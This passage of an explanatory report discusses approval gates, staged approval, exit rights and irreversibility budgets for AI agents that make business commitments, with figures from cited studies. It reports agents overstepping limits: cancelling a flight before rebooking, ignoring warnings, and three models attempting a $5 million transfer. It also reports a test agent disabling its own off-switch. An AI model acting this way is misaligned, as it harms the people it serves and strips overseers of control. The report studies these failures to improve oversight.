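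Suppose that company A's agent can't commit to anything without a manager's approval, and B knows it. A always waits, so B can safely lock in 60 every time. A single gate prevents the crash, but it lowers the average of the company that has it from 48 to 40. If both agents have gates, neither can lock in a demand before the managers see what the other side wants, and each company gets 50.

Both companies are therefore better off if both have gates than if neither does. But whatever the other company does, each gets more from the negotiation without a gate: 60 instead of 50 if the other has one, and 48 instead of 40 if it doesn't. Companies that cared only about bargaining would drop their gates. The calculation leaves out the benefit of catching bad contracts, which may be worth more than these differences. It also assumes that the manager always accepts 40. If the manager sometimes refused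 such demands to discourage others from making them, B would have a reason to be careful about demanding so much.

If both companies use gates, the race slows to the speed at which their managers make decisions, but it may not end. Each company could still announce a policy of never approving less than 60. If both did, no contract between them could be approved. People can at least notice the deadlock and change the policy, unless they have made it too hard to change.

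The two companies could also agree beforehand on what happens if their demands conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* examines arrangements in which agents bargain as they otherwise would, but replace a harmful conflict with something less harmful to both. In the cloud example, the fallback might be a monthly contract at $13,000 while the managers talk. A comfortable fallback could make both sides less afraid of deadlock, so that they ask for more. Part of the agenda is therefore to find conditions under which the fallback wouldn't encourage higher demands.

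It also warns that requiring human approval can block a helpful change if nobody is available to approve it. For example, two agents whose managers are both asleep may be unable to accept even a fallback that suits both companies. The managers should approve the fallback in advance, together with the limits for the negotiation.

A marketplace where agents trade could reduce the pressure to drop gates by applying one to everybody. For example, it could treat every contract with more than $50,000 in unavoidable payments as provisional for 24 hours, during which either company may withdraw. Neither agent could then gain by binding its company sooner, and a company with a careful reviewer wouldn't lose the contract to a company without one. Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, the marketplace's rules could determine when an agent's action counts as its company's. But sellers who prefer quick signatures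 could trade elsewhere, so the rule would work best in a marketplace they can't easily leave.

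## Irreversible actions that unfold over several periods

The approvals described so far mostly apply to a contract that an agent signs at a single moment. Other commitments, such as a building or a new accounting system, grow over months. If a manager approves the whole project once, the facts may change halfway through, but a manager who approves one step at a time may never learn the total cost.

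### A project in five stages

Suppose an agent proposes to replace a company's accounting system in five stages that cost $30,000 each. The new system will be worth $100,000 when it is complete and nothing before then. The whole project costs $150,000, so the company should refuse it.

If the agent requests approval one stage at a time, the manager sees a request for only $30,000. Each stage is also below the $52,000 threshold from the review test, so the agent might not need approval at all. The table shows the company's position after each stage.

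| Stages complete | Cost to finish | Result if the company stops | Result if it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150,000 | $0 | −$50,000 |
| 1 | $120,000 | −$30,000 | −$50,000 |
| 2 | $90,000 | −$60,000 | −$50,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | −$90,000 | −$50,000 |
| 4 | $30,000 | −$120,000 | −$50,000 |

After two stages, the company can spend another $90,000 to get a system worth $100,000. Continuing is then rational, because the company would lose $50,000 on the whole project if it finished but $60,000 if it stopped. This isn't the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing because of what has already been spent. A manager would make that mistake by continuing after one stage to avoid wasting $30,000, since finishing would then cost more than the system is worth.

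An aggregation rule would stop the second request, which brings the total to $60,000, when the manager could still cancel the project at a loss of $30,000. But with a threshold of $75,000, the gate would not stop a request until the third, which the manager should approve. Requiring the agent to state the cost of finishing the project in its first request is safer.

A single approval at the start can fail too. Suppose the agent honestly expects to need three stages, for a gain of $10,000, and the manager approves. After the first stage, the agent discovers that it needs five. The company would lose $30,000 by stopping now and $50,000 by finishing, but if nobody reviews the project again, the agent will finish it. If the agent makes this discovery only after the second stage, another review saves nothing, because by then finishing loses less than stopping. The agent should therefore begin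 with the work most likely to reveal a problem, such as converting the messiest records.

### How steps close off choices

A series of actions can be irreversible even when each one could be undone on its own. Suppose a company keeps two copies of its customer database. Deleting either copy is harmless while the other exists, but deleting both destroys the data. A reviewer who sees only the request to delete one copy can't tell whether the other still exists. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the same problem in military AI agents, whose minor, individually authorised actions can add up to something irreversible.

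A gate can catch some of these sequences if it keeps a history. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) built a guard that requires approval if an agent has read data and then tries to send anything to an unapproved destination. They tested it on recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have stopped that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before each change. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. However, all 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way of leaking data. The recordings also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

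Exit costs that grow over time cause a different problem, because a review can come too late even if the facts haven't changed. The exit cost of the record-storage contract discussed earlier passes the $52,000 threshold during the 16th month, so a first review after two years would miss that point. The company should schedule the review before the exit cost passes the threshold, even if the contract runs for much longer.

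An approval can also become outdated while the agent is still acting on it. An expiry date prevents an agent from starting work under an old approval, but a long project may continue for months after it starts. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a more detailed authorisation record, with a validity period, a limit on uses and the version of the policy that applied. If the agent repeats its request, it gets the existing record back and no additional permission. Such a record can prevent one approval from turning into several, but it can't show whether circumstances have changed, for example if the company now plans to close the product line.

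Interrupting an agent can do more harm than letting it finish. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight before they found that they couldn't make the new booking, which left the user with no flight. A gate between the two steps could cause the same harm if the reviewer answered too late. The agent should check for a seat first, and the reviewer should approve the cancellation and the new booking together.

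Gates therefore belong at points where the work can safely wait. In the accounting project, the company could pause for a week while both systems are running. If it paused between switching off the old system and starting the new one, nobody could send an invoice.

### Keeping a later decision useful

A company can arrange in advance for later decisions to matter. The table compares four ways to do this.

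| Arrangement | What it can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Staged approval | The choice about later stages and their cost | Money and time spent on earlier stages |
| Exit right | The freedom to leave at a known price | Lost time, or secrets the supplier has already revealed |
| Review trigger | A fresh decision when the facts change | Alternatives that earlier steps removed |
| Trial period | The old arrangement, if the company has kept it working | Losses from faults that appear after the trial |

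Staged approval means requiring separate approvals at set points and stopping the work if any is refused. It can justify a project that a manager would have to refuse in a single decision. Suppose the accounting system has a 20% chance of being worth $400,000 and is otherwise worthless, and the first stage reveals which. Its average value is $80,000, which is less than its $150,000 cost. With staged approval, the company pays $30,000 for the first stage and spends the remaining $120,000 only if the system proves to be worth $400,000. The company's average gain is then 0.2 × ($400,000 − $120,000) − $30,000 = $26,000.

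Committing in stages works only if the first stage reveals something and the manager is willing to stop. A manager who has told the board about the new system may prefer starting another stage to admitting failure. The company can make stopping easier by writing down beforehand what result would end the project, or by having someone else make the next decision.

Companies should negotiate exit rights before they sign, while other suppliers are still competing for the contract. After two years of storing records, the supplier knows the company would have to pay $77,000 to leave and can charge almost that much to help it move. A clause in the original contract requiring the supplier to export the records for $10,000 would save up to $67,000. The right has little value if the supplier goes bankrupt, so the company may also want regular copies of its records in a common format.

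A review trigger is a condition that sends the project back to the manager, such as a new forecast, a change in the supplier's terms or a missed deadline. For a staged project, the best trigger is based on how the cost of finishing compares with the value of the result. A trigger based only on money already spent might stop the project when it is nearly complete. An agent that underestimates the remaining work will fail to set off the trigger, so someone else should check its estimate periodically.

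Once a review changes the plan, the agent has to decide how much earlier work to undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a method that finds the earliest hard-to-undo step that conflicts with the new instructions. The method keeps everything before that step, then reverses or compensates for the later steps where possible. In simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event or arranging travel, the results were about as good as when the agent started over, and the agent wasted about a fifteenth as many steps. The simulation labelled each tool by how easily the agent could reverse its effects, which a company's own software may not do.

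A trial period lets the company try an arrangement before giving up the alternative. For example, it could run both accounting systems for three months and keep the old one up to date. But some faults take longer to appear. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day and takes six months on average, a three-month trial has about a 39% chance of revealing it and a one-year trial about 86%. A trial that didn't include the end of the year wouldn't reveal a problem with the year-end accounts. A long trial also makes it harder to go back, because staff get used to the new system and may forget how to use the old one.

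### The irreversibility budget

Sahoo proposes an irreversibility budget for the problem of small steps that add up. Each action *a* receives a score ι(*a*) from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for something fully irreversible such as authorising the release of a weapon. The scores accumulate:

total after *t* actions = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ)

A military commander sets the budget for each mission. When the total reaches the budget, the agent has to pause and ask a person for renewed authorisation. The agent also has to show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so that the commander can intervene earlier.

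The proposal includes a shared budget for groups of agents. In Sahoo's example, eight drones watch a river crossing. Each has a budget of 5, but together they may use only 25, so the group can reach its limit while every drone is still within its own. The example is hypothetical, and Sahoo acknowledges that the framework's measures still need calibration against real data.

Unlike a gate that considers each action separately, an irreversibility budget will eventually stop a long series of minor steps, whether or not the agent intends any harm. But it assumes that each action has a meaningful score and that adding the scores gives a meaningful total, and both assumptions are doubtful.

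The example of the two database copies shows why a fixed score can be wrong. Deleting the first copy should score near 0 and deleting the second should score 1, but both are the same action. If each deletion scores 0, the agent can destroy the database without using any of its budget. If each scores 1, the agent uses twice as much of its budget as it should.

Later events can also change how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a file and then restoring the saved original. This worked if nobody else had touched the file, but it erased any changes a colleague had made since. Deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look as it did before, but also destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime. An action that deserved a low score when the agent took it might therefore deserve a high one a week later.

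Reviewers may not agree on the scores either. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools for agents into five classes by how far someone could undo their effects. Sufi then rated 148 of them with an AI system's help, agreeing with the draft class for 75 and assigning a higher class to 67. Sufi had helped write the scheme and mostly approved the AI's suggestions in batches, so this wasn't an independent check. Even so, people who struggle to choose among five classes will probably find it even harder to tell a score of 0.3 from 0.4.

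Adding the scores creates further problems. With a budget of 5, one agent could take five completely irreversible actions before it had to ask, while another agent would have to ask after 50 emails that each scored 0.1, so the company would still need a gate for each severe action. In the accounting project, if each stage scored 0.3 and the budget was 1, the agent would not have to ask until after the fourth stage. By then the manager should clearly approve the last $30,000.

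Before an agent acts, the system in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed ones. It scores each step from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully recoverable, and gives the whole sequence the lowest of those scores instead of adding them up. One irreversible step therefore brings the score to 0, however safe the rest are. In the paper's tests, the system blocked any change that scored below 0.8 or could not be fully undone.

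Kang and colleagues tested the system with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains were for weaker models at the airline, while most models did worse in the shop. The task score measures whether the agent helped the customer, so it doesn't measure how much damage the system prevented.

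Scoring a series of steps by its worst step catches severe actions but ignores risk that builds up over many steps. A hundred steps that each scored 0.9 would all pass the 0.8 limit. If 0.9 meant a 90% chance of recovery and the chances were independent, the agent would have only a 35% chance of recovering from all of the first ten steps. A company might need one rule for the worst step and another for the total.

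*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) replaces abstract scores with the loss expected to remain after refunds and other remedies. This makes it easier to compare a cancelled order with a signed contract. In the paper's simulation, 50 purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate a total loss of $250,000. A price alert prompts many agents to buy at once. With only individual limits, losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. Losses never exceeded it when the agents shared a budget and the system used a cautious estimate of the loss on each order.

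But the result depended on the losses being independent. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler repeated the simulation with a price alert that also reduced the share of money the company could recover from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the budget's records showed no problem. Correcting the estimates during the rush helped only if the system noticed the change almost immediately. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that adding up charges suits a few closely supervised agents better than a large fleet whose agents react to the same events.

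Some losses can't sensibly be added together. A company might know what a cancelled contract costs, but not how much lost reputation equals an hour without its website. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that such losses may need separate budgets, though the simulation doesn't test this.

A budget can also cause the interruption it is meant to prevent. If the budget runs out just after the agent has switched off the old accounting system, pausing is the most harmful response. Before starting, the agent should reserve enough of the budget for the whole sequence, or at least enough to return to a safe state.

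### Two earlier measures of lost options

Researchers tried to measure lost options before language-model agents were common, mostly in reinforcement learning. They subtracted a penalty from the system's reward when an action closed off too many possibilities. Both methods below measure the situation an action leaves behind, so they can treat deleting the second database copy differently from deleting the first.

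Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, counted how many situations the agent could no longer bring about. Let *s* be the situation after the agent acts and *s*′ the situation if it had done nothing. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to situation *x*, and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible situations *S*:

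*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1 ÷ |*S*|) × Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Suppose the company is running both accounting systems, and an agent is trying to save storage space. There are four possible situations: only the old system runs, both run, the new one runs with the old one archived, and the new one runs with the old one deleted. The agent can reach all four from any of the first three, but after it deletes the old system, it can reach only the last.

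Archiving the old system therefore has a penalty of 0, and deleting it has a penalty of 3/4. Suppose deletion earns a reward of 0.5 for the space it saves and archiving earns 0.3. Without the penalty, the agent would delete the system. With the penalty subtracted, deletion is worth −0.25 and archiving is still worth 0.3, so the agent archives it. A designer can change this balance by adjusting the penalty's weight. A lower weight can let the agent take an irreversible action when the task requires one.

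It is difficult to choose a baseline for judging an agent's effects. An agent that compares everything with the starting situation has a reason to stop people from changing it. In one test, such an agent moved a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. An agent that compares everything with a world in which it never acted has an incentive to undo its own work. One such agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent.

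Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But this comparison misses delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, it would break by then even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the comparison doesn't count the damage. A manager who approves a project one stage at a time can make a similar mistake by comparing each request only with the current situation, which already includes the effects of earlier stages. Krakovna and colleagues corrected for delayed effects by also predicting what would happen later after each choice.

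Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reachable situations to achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several extra goals besides its task. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could achieve extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

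*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

The weight λ determines how cautious the agent is. The table applies the method to the accounting example with three extra goals and invented values.

| Extra goal | Do nothing | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a tax audit from old records | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Run the payroll | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Free storage for other projects | 5 | 7 | 10 |

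Archiving changes the values by a total of 3, and deleting changes them by 15. Dividing these changes by 25, the total for doing nothing, gives penalties of 0.12 and 0.6. If λ is 1 and the task rewards are 0.3 and 0.5 as before, archiving is worth 0.18 and deleting is worth −0.1.

The formula penalises the extra storage as well as the lost records. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve its goals. If the formula counted only losses, the agent could resist correction without penalty.

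In small grid-based simulations, Turner and colleagues found that a handful of randomly generated extra goals could be enough to prevent side effects, without anyone having to list the possible kinds of damage. But the simplest version of the method still disabled its own off-switch in one test, because the shutdown would have come a step later and the penalty barely reflected it.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later took up the method in research on keeping AI systems from seeking power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the difficulty of choosing λ by adjusting it as results come in, with a mathematical guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This would suit a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, but a company that signs a few three-year contracts would get results too slowly for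 the adjustment to be useful. A low average rate of failure also doesn't rule out a single severe one, such as the deletion of the company's records.

Both original methods also need a model of what the agent could still reach or achieve. Researchers can calculate this for a grid with a few dozen squares, but a company has no complete list of its possible futures. Kang and colleagues, like Waghmare and Sufi, avoid the calculation by describing in advance how to undo the effects of each tool, but someone has to keep those descriptions accurate.

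### Whether agents notice irreversible steps

An agent that reliably recognised an irreversible step could stop and ask without any score or budget. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs in one detail, such as a missing instruction or conflicting evidence, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pair completely right.

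The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. On average, the models correctly handled about 81% of the tasks where they should act but only 59% of those where they should hold back.

The models were no more careful when a task involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They correctly held back in 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. In three-quarters of the failures where the warning appeared during the task, the agent carried on after receiving it. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

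The study tested models from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But progress on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee this, because some newer models in the study had become better at completing tasks and worse at holding back. The tasks were also short. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated business in which an agent's purchases affect later sales and cash, which is closer to managing a long contract.

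Agents may do better if their software makes them look for mistakes before acting. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure in which the agent predicts the effect of an action, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It tests each one with steps that change nothing, and acts only if it has ruled them all out. For instance, before deleting an old accounting system, an agent might suspect that the archive is incomplete and try to open last year's invoices. Oh and colleagues report that this procedure worked better than methods that look for confirmation that an action is right.

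A company could require such a check before a proposal reaches the gate. The company shouldn't let the agent decide whether the gate applies, because an agent that doesn't notice an irreversible step won't ask for approval.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Zhai and colleagues show how the consequences of changing a plan depend on what the agent has already done. If the agent has only read a file, there is nothing to undo. If it has created a file, deleting it takes one more step. Cancelling a ticket may incur a fee that planning cannot avoid. If the agent has deleted the only copy of some data, or a payment has become final, no later step can satisfy a new instruction that needs the data back or the payment reversed. This follows from their definition of an irreversible action, so it would also hold for a more capable model.

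A company can reduce the number of such actions by changing the tools its agents use. It can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, move deleted files to an archive, or arrange a project so that the irreversible step comes last. These changes leave more time for a decision before the effect becomes final.

Some actions still reach a point after which they can't be fully undone. Suppose an agent emails customers' medical records to the wrong company, and someone there reads them. The sender still has its copy of the records, and it may persuade the recipient to delete the message. It can also apologise and pay compensation. But only a decision made before the email was sent could have kept the records private.
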